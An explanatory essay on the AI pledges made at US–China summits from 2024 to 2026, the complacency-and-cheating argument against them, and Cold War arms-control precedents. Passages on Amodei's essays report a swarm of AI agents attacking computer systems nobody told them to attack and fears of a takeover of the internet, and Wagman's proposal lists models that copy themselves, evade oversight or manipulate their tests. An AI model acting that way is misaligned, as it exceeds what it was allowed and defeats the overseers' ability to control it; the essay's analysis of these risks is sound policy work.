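# Complacency and cheating risks in trusting Chinese or American AI pledges

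## What the United States and China have promised each other on AI

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2024, their presidents have made each other a few promises about human control of nuclear weapons, human involvement in other military decisions, and a line of communication for emergencies involving AI. Some people in both countries want much more, including limits on how companies develop the most powerful systems. Others think such agreements are dangerous because the side that keeps its word will grow complacent while the other secretly cheats, and will find out too late to catch up. Americans usually make this argument about China, but Beijing has its own reasons to doubt American promises.

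At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, the two sides agreed to hold government talks on AI. The promises made since 2024 came out of five meetings between presidents, in Lima in 2024, Busan in 2025, and Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. None of these meetings produced a treaty or a way for either side to check on the other. The two governments published separate accounts of each meeting instead of a joint text, so working out what they agreed partly requires comparing the accounts.

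### Pledges, treaties and verification

A pledge is a political promise by a government or a company that no court or treaty body can enforce. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to join a treaty. Treaties normally set out what each party must do, how long the obligations last and how a party may leave. A pledge requires neither Senate consent nor such terms. It can be a sentence in a press release or an official's remark after a summit, and a later president can drop it without repealing anything. Breaking a pledge can still damage the reputation of the government or company that made it, because other governments remember.

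Verification is any process that gives one party evidence of whether the other is keeping an agreement. New START, the 2010 US–Russian nuclear treaty, let each side make up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required both to exchange data on their missiles and bombers. States also use their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which diplomats call national technical means and which work without the other side's help. Washington and Moscow wrote that phrase into their 1972 arms agreements, and each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment. None of the US–China promises on AI has a verification clause. Both governments remain free to watch each other by national technical means, but neither has a right to the other's help.

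Cheating means secretly breaking a commitment while appearing to keep it, which is different from withdrawing openly. The United States gave Russia six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so the Russians could plan accordingly. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly kept a large weapons programme going while the other parties went on believing in the ban. Pledges have no exit clause, so a government can drop one without telling anybody, and outsiders may then struggle to tell whether it has withdrawn or cheated.

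### Lima, November 2024: nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House announced afterwards that neither country would give AI control of nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters the agreement showed that the two countries could manage risk responsibly while competing. The Star added that the agreement was not prompted by fear that either country was about to hand over control.

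The formal wording was a little narrower than the headlines. The two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This doesn't cover the many other jobs that software might do in a nuclear force, such as sorting warning data. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same commitment. It is the only US–China promise on AI that both rules out a particular use and appears in both governments' accounts.

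The promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons has no verification mechanism. Neither side offered to show the other its launch procedures, and satellites cannot show whether a person or a machine makes a decision inside a command post. Biden and Xi also did not create a body where either country could take a complaint about the other. Biden made the promise as a matter of policy, so his successors have no legal duty to keep it.

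### Busan, October 2025: working together

On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump, who had returned to the presidency that January, met Xi in Busan, South Korea. They spent most of the meeting on trade and agreed to work together on AI, but made no more specific commitment on it. The Chinese account listed AI among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, along with fighting telecoms fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's summary of the deal was about trade, including rare earths, fentanyl ingredients and soybeans.

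The two presidents named no date and no forbidden act, so it is hard to say what would count as breaking this pledge, and neither side had anything to verify. Seven months later, analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai were still asking in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the two governments could get from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation.

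### Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to talk

Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 produced a more definite result. Four days after it ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a press briefing that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Guo was answering a question, not reading out a communiqué.

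In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) matched this, citing a Reuters report that officials were planning talks for September, before Xi's return visit. These would be the first US–China talks on AI under Trump. The Biden administration held a round in Geneva in May 2024, as agreed at Woodside.

Teams from the two governments then discussed AI during trade consultations in the days before the September summit, and Beijing called the exchanges candid and constructive, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Unusually, a promise to meet needs no inspectors, because each side can see whether the other attends.

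### Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel

During Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, the two governments named the talks and added a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the visit.

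Both governments put this promise in writing. The White House published its version late on Friday night in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. Beijing followed on Saturday with a numbered list, which Xinhua carried under the title *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Item seven covers the AI dialogue and the channel. The list records what the leaders discussed and settled, and it is not legally binding.

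The American and Chinese versions are nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes them together. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and mention "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version puts the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese version puts it "in" November.

A small but more visible difference is the name. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese version keeps "AI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's own list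 does not reflect any such agreement.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a slightly larger agreement than either document does. He said the presidents had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The White House's sentences on the dialogue and the channel do not include this commitment.

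Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Nobody has said publicly when either side must use it. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and how much notice each government would owe the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold, a government that stays silent about an accident has not clearly broken its pledge.

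The summit came closer to a formal document on military crisis communication than on AI. The two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on the subject "as soon as possible". An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". But it also quoted a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

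In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These were hopes for the next round of talks. Trump had said in September, according to the same report, that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

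### Shenzhen, November 2026: military decisions

Trump and Xi held the fifth meeting on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They met for about an hour, amid new American restrictions on advanced AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Accounts differ on what the two men agreed about AI there. The Chinese version is in Xinhua's report of the meeting, which the agency's Russian service published as *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). In it Xi says that the two countries should step up their contacts, guard against AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua writes that the two sides agreed on joint decisions, such as drawing up an action plan for the relationship, but it presents the statement on AI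 only as Xi's view of what should happen.

Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) nonetheless reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The article is a thin source and doesn't define the phrase, which could cover almost anything.

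The most concrete claim came a day later, from Bessent alone. Back in the United States, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He said first that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and second that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might not. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", so how much those words would permit would have to be settled in any future text.

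There is no written text yet of the agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI, and neither government mentioned it in the statements it released after the meeting. Xinhua's line about human control does not mention weapons or armed forces. Neither side has explained how the arrangement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The presidents may well have said something of the kind to each other, since Bessent travelled to China for the summit and called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements. But if the Chinese armed forces let an AI system choose its own targets next year, Washington's only proof that China had promised otherwise would be an American official's television interview. Beijing would be in the same position if the American armed forces did so first.

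The Shenzhen promise covers far more military activity than the Lima one, but the evidence that it exists is far weaker. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

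## The case against trusting an AI pledge, and the replies

Critics of AI agreements with China argue that a promise can leave the United States worse off than no promise. They worry less about the existing pledges than about future limits on how companies build AI, which would be much more burdensome to keep. When Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to hold AI talks, critics were already warning that Beijing would not honor any deal, The Washington Times (2023) reported.

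### Four premises

The full argument runs as follows:

1. A pledge relaxes the side that keeps it, which then spends less, watches less or prepares less. This is the lulling effect.
2. The rival has a reason to cheat and the means to do it.
3. The cheating goes unseen.
4. The cheating costs the honest side dearly.

The case against trusting a pledge depends on all four premises. Suppose the two governments promised that no company would let AI systems design their own successors without people directing the work. If American companies obeyed but kept the staff, chips and plans to resume, and American intelligence agencies kept looking for violations, a Chinese breach would set the United States back only by the time it took to restart. If China's leaders feared losing control of such systems as much as the Americans did, they would have little reason to break the promise. If an American agency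 found a secret Chinese project within weeks, Washington could drop the promise before the project had got far. If the project added little to what Chinese companies could do openly, finding it late would hardly matter.

If each of the four premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is about 24 per cent. The true figure would be higher because they aren't really independent, since a government that has stopped watching is more likely to miss a breach. Even a modest chance could justify refusing to sign if the loss were severe enough.

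### Leaving openly is a different danger

*AI Dialogue with China*, which the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published the week before the May 2026 Beijing summit, frames its discussion with two historical failures. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built warships without treaty limits, after the other navies had spent years planning around those limits. The Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons.

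Of the two failures, only the Soviet one was cheating. R Street blames both on the fact that compliance is hard to verify and countries lose little by defecting, but verification does not explain the Japanese failure. Japan announced its exit, and R Street itself treats warship tonnage as the kind of measure that AI lacks. The other navies' problem was that they could not adapt quickly.

The remedies also differ, since a long notice period and a shipyard kept ready to build help against a partner that withdraws openly, while inspectors help against one that lies. The US–China pledges on AI include neither kind of remedy. Senator Edward Markey warned of open reversal in 2023, when he said that nothing Xi told Biden would bind the next two presidents. He wanted Congress to require a human role in nuclear launches by law, so that at least American policy would outlast the president who made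 it.

### Whether the honest side relaxes

Supporters of this argument defend its claim about complacency least. R Street advises continuing to talk, setting up crisis channels and agreeing on voluntary norms, but signing no binding limits. Voluntary norms are unverified promises, so this advice would be dangerous if such promises made the United States complacent. R Street's fear must therefore be a different one. It fears that American companies would obey a binding limit and fall behind, even if their government stayed alert.

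Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy and the physicist Michael Hochberg come closer to a claim about complacency. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they recall that the other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond. This example suggests a variant of the argument in which the breach isn't concealed, but the honest side still does nothing.

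The variant counts against agreements only if the treaty itself weakened countries' will to respond. Dodge and Hochberg do not show that it did, and countries exhausted by a world war might have been just as slow to rearm without a treaty.

### Beijing's reasons to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg make the boldest claim about motive. They give two reasons why China favours AI arms control, the first being that "Beijing intends to cheat". They argue that companies in the United States and its allies will more or less obey a treaty because courts and laws enforce it. In China, they argue, the Communist Party is above the law and can make sure that nobody applies the rules to Chinese developers.

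This asymmetry is a serious point about treaties but a weaker one about pledges, which American courts cannot enforce either. Congress and the press might still make a breach harder to hide in Washington than in Beijing.

The claim about intent rests almost entirely on analogy. Dodge and Hochberg compare China with Weimar and Nazi Germany and with the Soviet Union, and add that China habitually dodges its obligations under trade agreements. They cite no Chinese document, official or intelligence finding that describes a plan to cheat on an AI agreement. The trade comparison at least concerns China's own conduct, but commitments on tariffs and subsidies differ greatly from a promise about dangerous AI systems.

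Their other reason is that China trails in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, and therefore gains from anything that slows the leader. This gives China a motive to negotiate, but not necessarily a motive to cheat. If an agreement capped AI capabilities at a fixed level, the trailing country could catch up to the cap without breaking the agreement.

James Lewis, a distinguished fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, or CEPA, makes a similar point with better evidence. He thinks Beijing may be tempted to negotiate in order to hamper American progress, and recalls that in talks on conventional arms China deliberately proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones. American negotiators could spot a lopsided threshold by reading an agreement before signing it, but they could not detect a secret laboratory that way.

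Events since July also give some reason to doubt that China is eager for limits it can exploit. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Beijing rejected the idea. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attributed the rejection to geopolitics and thought that China's position might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. A government that planned to sign and cheat could have welcomed Amodei's proposal. But Beijing may want limits on its own terms, so the rejection isn't conclusive.

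Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that both sides have a motive to cheat. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) points out that China would have every reason to defect if it restrained its own developers while believing that American laboratories were secretly pressing ahead. Fear of being cheated can therefore lead a government to cheat even if neither had planned to.

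Wagman replies that an agreement should cover only outcomes that neither government wants. She lists AI systems that copy themselves without human help, speed up the development of their successors, evade oversight or enable catastrophic biological or cyber attacks. Emily Otto of CEPA sees the same common ground. In *AI Safety*, a collection of short forecasts (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), she predicts that either country would scramble to stop AI systems from improving themselves once it saw them heading for catastrophe.

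That shared interest weakens the motive to cheat but doesn't remove it. A government may fear an uncontrolled AI system and still believe that its engineers can go a little further than the rival's without losing control.

### Whether anyone would notice

The critics have a stronger argument about detection. R Street argues that counting a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, gives no reliable measure of what the model can do, and that a research programme that respects a treaty looks the same as one that violates it. Dodge and Hochberg write more bluntly, "Proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible." They do not explain why company secrets would make verification impossible. They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing their longer discussion of verification.

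Lewis thinks that calls for an international agreement are "premature", partly because nobody yet knows what to measure. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which states restrict missile exports, bases its limits on a missile's range and the weight it can carry, but AI has no equally durable thresholds. He also says an agreement would first require a shared sense of threat, like the one the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Washington and Moscow, and that China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing.

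Lewis also gives an example of the opposite error. The United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to tie it to a secret weapons programme. Poor evidence can lead a government to punish a partner that has kept its word, and the four-premise argument leaves out this risk.

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, deny outright that cheating would stay hidden. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), they propose that each country place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would question staff, visit data centres and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, most of which the companies already keep. They would not need to count parameters, because they could see what a team was training and why.

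Auditors would look for undeclared laboratories by comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power each country declared. They would also check satellite images and electricity use.

The obvious objection is that neither government would open its companies to a rival's inspectors. Choussat and Khoja reply that spies can steal much of the information anyway, and that rising danger could create the political will to allow inspections. If one side refused or later withdrew access, they say, the other could slow it down with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks. That might work, but a government that feared such coercion would have another reason to hide its projects.

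Their main precedent is the American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, so this reply also relies on analogy. Warheads are objects in known places, while an AI agreement might forbid a kind of experiment run on ordinary chips. Leicht and Singer regard verification tools as essential where trust is scarce, but they call the science behind them "nascent" and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible.

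Most advocates of strict limits don't ask anyone to rely on a promise alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. They made verification a key part of it because the parties do not trust each other. The report that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July calls for a "verified slowdown". The objection that cheating would go unseen is stronger against the pledges governments have actually made than against these proposals, which depend on whether the verification would work.

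### The price of being cheated

Dodge and Hochberg argue that under Cold War treaties, the United States learned less about the weapons it had agreed to limit, while a cheating opponent went on learning. An honest country that stopped a line of AI research could likewise fall behind, and could also lose the expertise it needed to recognise what the cheating country was doing. They think the United States should sign nothing, deny China and its allies advanced chips and the tools to make them, and develop AI as fast as possible.

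The case for signing nothing also depends on how dangerous an unrestrained race would be, and Amodei (2026) thinks the danger has grown sharply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that AI now speeds up its own development, and he describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

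Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

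Amodei accepts much of the sceptics' case, including that an authoritarian government might cheat undetected and that losing the American lead would do grave harm. But he does not think these dangers rule out every agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and he supports both cooperation with China on safety and continued American export controls. The controls would help protect the United States if cooperation failed, but Beijing may see them as proof that Washington wants China to stay behind.

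Amodei also runs a company near the front of the race, and a slower race could protect its position. Wagman considered this a fair reason for suspicion but found the safety concerns much harder to dismiss after the events of the summer.

She would tie restraint to warning signs agreed in advance, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards, both countries would slow or stop specified kinds of work. Companies could otherwise carry on at full speed, so an honest side would give up less than under a permanent limit.

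Most of these signs appear inside a company, where the other government cannot see them. Amodei's evaluators could see them, but Wagman concedes that this solves the problem only within a laboratory and leaves the rival government uninformed. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, so she asks only that cheating be easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better strategy.

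Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, models those costs on the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. She chaired its risk group. Expert reviewers assess each country, and those that fall short face real consequences. She prefers this to the nuclear precedent because nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites and tests, whereas private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Under her proposal, countries that complied would gain trust and market access, and the others would face rising costs.

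A small country that depends on foreign banks has a strong reason to satisfy the reviewers. The United States and China are much harder to shut out, which is probably why Wagman wants a wider coalition, such as the Group of 20, to stand behind any bilateral deal. Even then, the penalties would start only after someone had detected the cheating.

### What to sign now

The two camps disagree less about the next step than about the distant one. Kevin Allison of CEPA expected the September summit to produce at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks. Within days the presidents agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, and Amodei applauded the channel. The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds "Don't count them out either."

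Like R Street, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges, run by specialists from government agencies, in which neither side trades concessions. R Street had criticized Beijing for sending diplomats without technical training to the Biden-era talks, and the Trump administration for putting its Treasury secretary in charge of the next ones.

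Brookings and R Street disagree about where the talks should lead. Brookings would allow red lines and restrictions on releasing models eventually, once the talks had restored some minimum of trust. R Street thinks the main danger would be dialogue drifting into enforceable limits.

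## Whether arms control made the West complacent

American critics argued that the 1963 nuclear test ban would make the side that kept it complacent, and made the same argument about most later agreements with the Soviet Union. Those agreements are the best available evidence on whether pledges have this effect, although most were treaties, which bind governments more tightly than the AI pledges do.

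A complacent government might spend less on its forces, put less effort into watching its rival, or become reluctant to accuse the rival of cheating. It could do one of these without the others, for example by keeping quiet about a violation while buying more missiles than ever. There is little evidence that arms control agreements cut American defence spending, but rather more that they made governments slow to accuse rivals of cheating.

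### The fear of euphoria in 1963

On 5 August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space (National Security Archive, 2003) but allowed them underground. In the Senate hearings that followed, several witnesses worried more about the treaty's effect on Western attitudes than about its terms.

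Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research group, collected critics' warnings about the treaty in *Lulling and Stifling* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that people who hate war are drawn to any pact that promises peace, and that such a pact is too often "a first step on the path to disaster". The strategist Robert Strausz-Hupé, an advocate of freeing Eastern Europe from Soviet control, disliked "the psychological atmosphere" the treaty had generated. The physicist Edward Teller could imagine America's allies signing the treaty even though they realised it would make it harder for the United States to help them.

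General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted the treaty approved. He expected the Soviets to cheat with secret tests, according to TIME's *Defense*, but he told the Senate that the Chiefs' most serious reservations concerned "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance".

American nuclear programmes did not slacken in the way he feared. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued to the Senate that the ban could even widen the American lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) recounts that McNamara privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both countries should keep expanding their forces. The United States later carried out more than 700 underground tests, under safeguards that the Senate demanded in return for its consent. A week after the treaty took effect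 that October, it launched the first Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions in space.

American defence spending fell from about $55 billion in the 1964 budget year to about $51 billion in 1965. The test ban may have made that easier politically, but Kennedy's large missile purchases were also tailing off and Lyndon Johnson wanted a lean budget. The Vietnam War soon reversed the fall.

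Cameron explains why successive presidents kept expanding and modernising the nuclear arsenal while they negotiated. New weapons persuaded sceptical hawks at home that the United States could still defend its interests, and reassured allies who feared that Washington might abandon them. On this account, the agreements gave presidents another reason to buy weapons.

### Détente and the defence budget

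The argument returned in the 1970s with détente, the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two small missile-defence sites, and an interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

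Shortly before the signing, national security adviser Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that Senator Peter Dominick thought any SALT agreement would end the flow of money from Congress. Kissinger called Dominick an idiot, according to the State Department's *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

Krepon quotes a more considered answer that Kissinger gave at a White House briefing meant to win over Congress. The deepest question, Kissinger said, was "not whether we can trust the Soviets, but whether we can trust ourselves". He argued that nobody could ask the country to keep tension going just to fund programmes it needed for its survival anyway.

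This is a good answer about how a democracy ought to behave, but it doesn't show that Congress would do so. If voters pay for defence only when they are frightened, an agreement that calms them will cost the armed forces money, however unwise that is. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, seems to have had the same worry. Kissinger (1972) reported in a cable to the White House that when he met Zhou in June 1972, Zhou strongly hinted that the United States should keep its defences up. Beijing distrusted Moscow and had its own reasons for wanting the Americans to stay alert.

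American defence spending fell as a share of gross domestic product in the 1970s, but the decline began before the SALT I agreements and was slower after them. The share was about 9 per cent in the 1968 budget year, at the height of the Vietnam War, and about 6.5 per cent in the 1972 budget year, which ended five weeks after Nixon signed the agreements. By 1979 it was about 4.5 per cent, so the annual fall had slowed from roughly 0.65 percentage points to 0.3. The armed forces shrank from about 3.5 million people to 2.3 million by the summer of 1972, and lost only about 300,000 more by 1979.

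Withdrawal from Vietnam explains most of the early fall in US defence spending. In the mid-1970s a recession, high inflation and competition from social programmes squeezed the budget further. Public opinion also doesn't fit well with the claim that arms control lulled Americans into complacency. Gallup found that about half of Americans thought the country spent too much on defence in 1969 and 1971, before any SALT agreement, but only about a third thought so by 1976. Arms control could still have had a small effect, since the budget might have recovered sooner without détente, but the decline clearly did not begin with it.

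The American nuclear forces that SALT I covered grew in the respect that mattered most, with strategic warheads rising from under 6,000 in 1972 to more than 9,000 by the end of the decade. The agreement left the United States free to fit several warheads to each missile (MIRV) and to develop a new missile submarine, which became the Trident. In *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), written to defend the deal, the administration promoted the fact that it was stopping some Soviet programmes while continuing its own. The number of American land-based missiles stayed flat, but it had already been flat since 1967.

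Complacency looks most plausible in missile defence, because the United States largely gave it up. But the BriefNotes also conceded that Congress would never have paid for the full Safeguard system, the missile defence then under construction. Nixon similarly told Kissinger in private, where he had less reason to put a gloss on things, that they could not have got any more sites. Congress later voted to close the only Safeguard site built, in the year it became fully operational, although the treaty allowed it to stay open. Opponents objected to the system's cost and doubted that it would work, and neither objection depended on the treaty.

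Critics of détente had a better case about Soviet behavior. Soviet strategic warheads grew from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, according to *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021) by David Trachtenberg, a former deputy under secretary of defense and a senior scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy. His figures show that SALT failed to restrain Moscow as many of its supporters had hoped, but not that it made Washington complacent.

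Michaela Dodge, his colleague at the institute, conflates the two claims. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) writes that the Soviets built up "even as the United States stopped its nuclear buildup". That is true of launchers but not of warheads. She is more convincing when she notes that the United States deliberately limited the accuracy and power of its missiles so as not to threaten Soviet silos. But this policy followed a theory about how to prevent nuclear war. The officials who held it may have been wrong, but they were not inattentive to the Soviet Union.

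The backlash against détente eventually raised defence spending. Senator Henry Jackson, the Committee on the Present Danger and other critics attacked the second SALT treaty, which Jimmy Carter signed in 1979. While seeking Senate votes for it, Carter approved a large new missile, the MX, and promised bigger defence budgets. He shelved the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and it never entered into force, but spending still rose. It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the fight over the treaty and how much from events in Afghanistan and Iran.

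The most systematic test is *Superpower Arms Control* (Carnesale and Haass, 1987), a collection of case studies that includes a chapter by Sean Lynn-Jones on the lulling and stimulating effects of arms control. *Foreign Affairs* asked in its review whether agreements lulled the United States into spending less on defence, and answered, "Not by the book's evidence—quite the contrary."

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned that work and had an obvious interest in the answer. But Trachtenberg, who thinks arms control has mostly failed, agrees on this point. He writes that the agreements did not reduce military spending, and that several administrations presented them to the Senate as requiring full funding for new nuclear weapons. He means this as a criticism, because supporters had promised savings, but it is also a concession that the lulling argument is wrong, at least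 in its simplest form.

### Reagan and the naval precedent

When Ronald Reagan was considering treaties to cut nuclear arsenals, Norman Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary* magazine, warned him against them. Podhoretz argued that, like the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, they would bring "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side".

Reagan's treaties did not make the West complacent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the United States then used the talks that led to the 1991 START treaty to shift the nuclear balance in its favour. American defence budgets fell sharply in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

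The naval precedent is harder to dismiss. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States imposed a ten-to-six ratio on Japan, and the treaty limited fortified bases in the Pacific, as John Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

The United States then built less than the treaty allowed. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller than battleships, but the United States laid down no new ones until late 1926, years after Japan and Britain had started theirs. The treaty's limits therefore cannot explain the delay. Either the treaty made Congress feel safe, or Congress did not want to pay for ships anyway.

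Most of the evidence suggests that the United States held back on naval building more to save money than because arms control had made it complacent. Senator William Borah was already pressing for large naval cuts in 1920, before the Washington conference met. The Depression tightened budgets further. Roosevelt began to rebuild the fleet in 1933, partly with public works money, to create jobs. In March 1934, twelve years after the Washington treaty, Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised a navy up to the treaty limits.

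There is some evidence the other way, though. After a naval conference in Geneva failed in 1927, the Coolidge administration asked for many more cruisers, and Congress authorised fifteen in 1929. Herbert Hoover then delayed three of them that summer to help talks with Britain. Diplomacy had a small effect on the pace of building, even if it didn't cause the reluctance to build.

Dodge makes nearly the same point, despite her hostility to arms control. She writes that the agreements helped democracies justify the disarmament they already wanted because of exhaustion after the First World War and the economic crisis of the 1930s. A treaty that gives a country an excuse to disarm does some harm, but far less than one that persuades it to disarm. She also quotes the columnist Walter Lippmann's complaint that none of Hitler's advances between 1933 and 1939 moved Congress to take important measures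 to arm the country. Washington had negotiated no arms limits with Berlin, so this slowness needs a different explanation.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and it was free of the treaty's limits two years later. The notice period gave the United States time to react, but it reacted slowly. It laid down its first new battleship in October 1937, about a week before Japan laid down the giant *Yamato*. In 1938 Congress voted for a fleet larger than the old limits allowed, and in 1940 it voted for a far larger one.

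### Watching and accusing

There is little sign that arms control made American intelligence agencies watch the Soviet Union less closely, though this leaves open whether it made Washington hesitate to accuse Moscow of cheating. SALT I relied on satellites and other national technical means for verification, which gave Washington another reason to maintain them. When the United States lost its listening posts in Iran after the 1979 revolution, American officials treated the loss as a serious problem for SALT II. By the early 1980s the CIA was monitoring Soviet missile tests from western China, in partnership with Beijing.

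Dodge argues that a government which has presented a treaty as a triumph does not want to tell voters that the other side is cheating. It would be admitting that it had left them less safe, and would probably have to ask for more money for defence. Supporters of arms control may also accuse it of wrecking the process.

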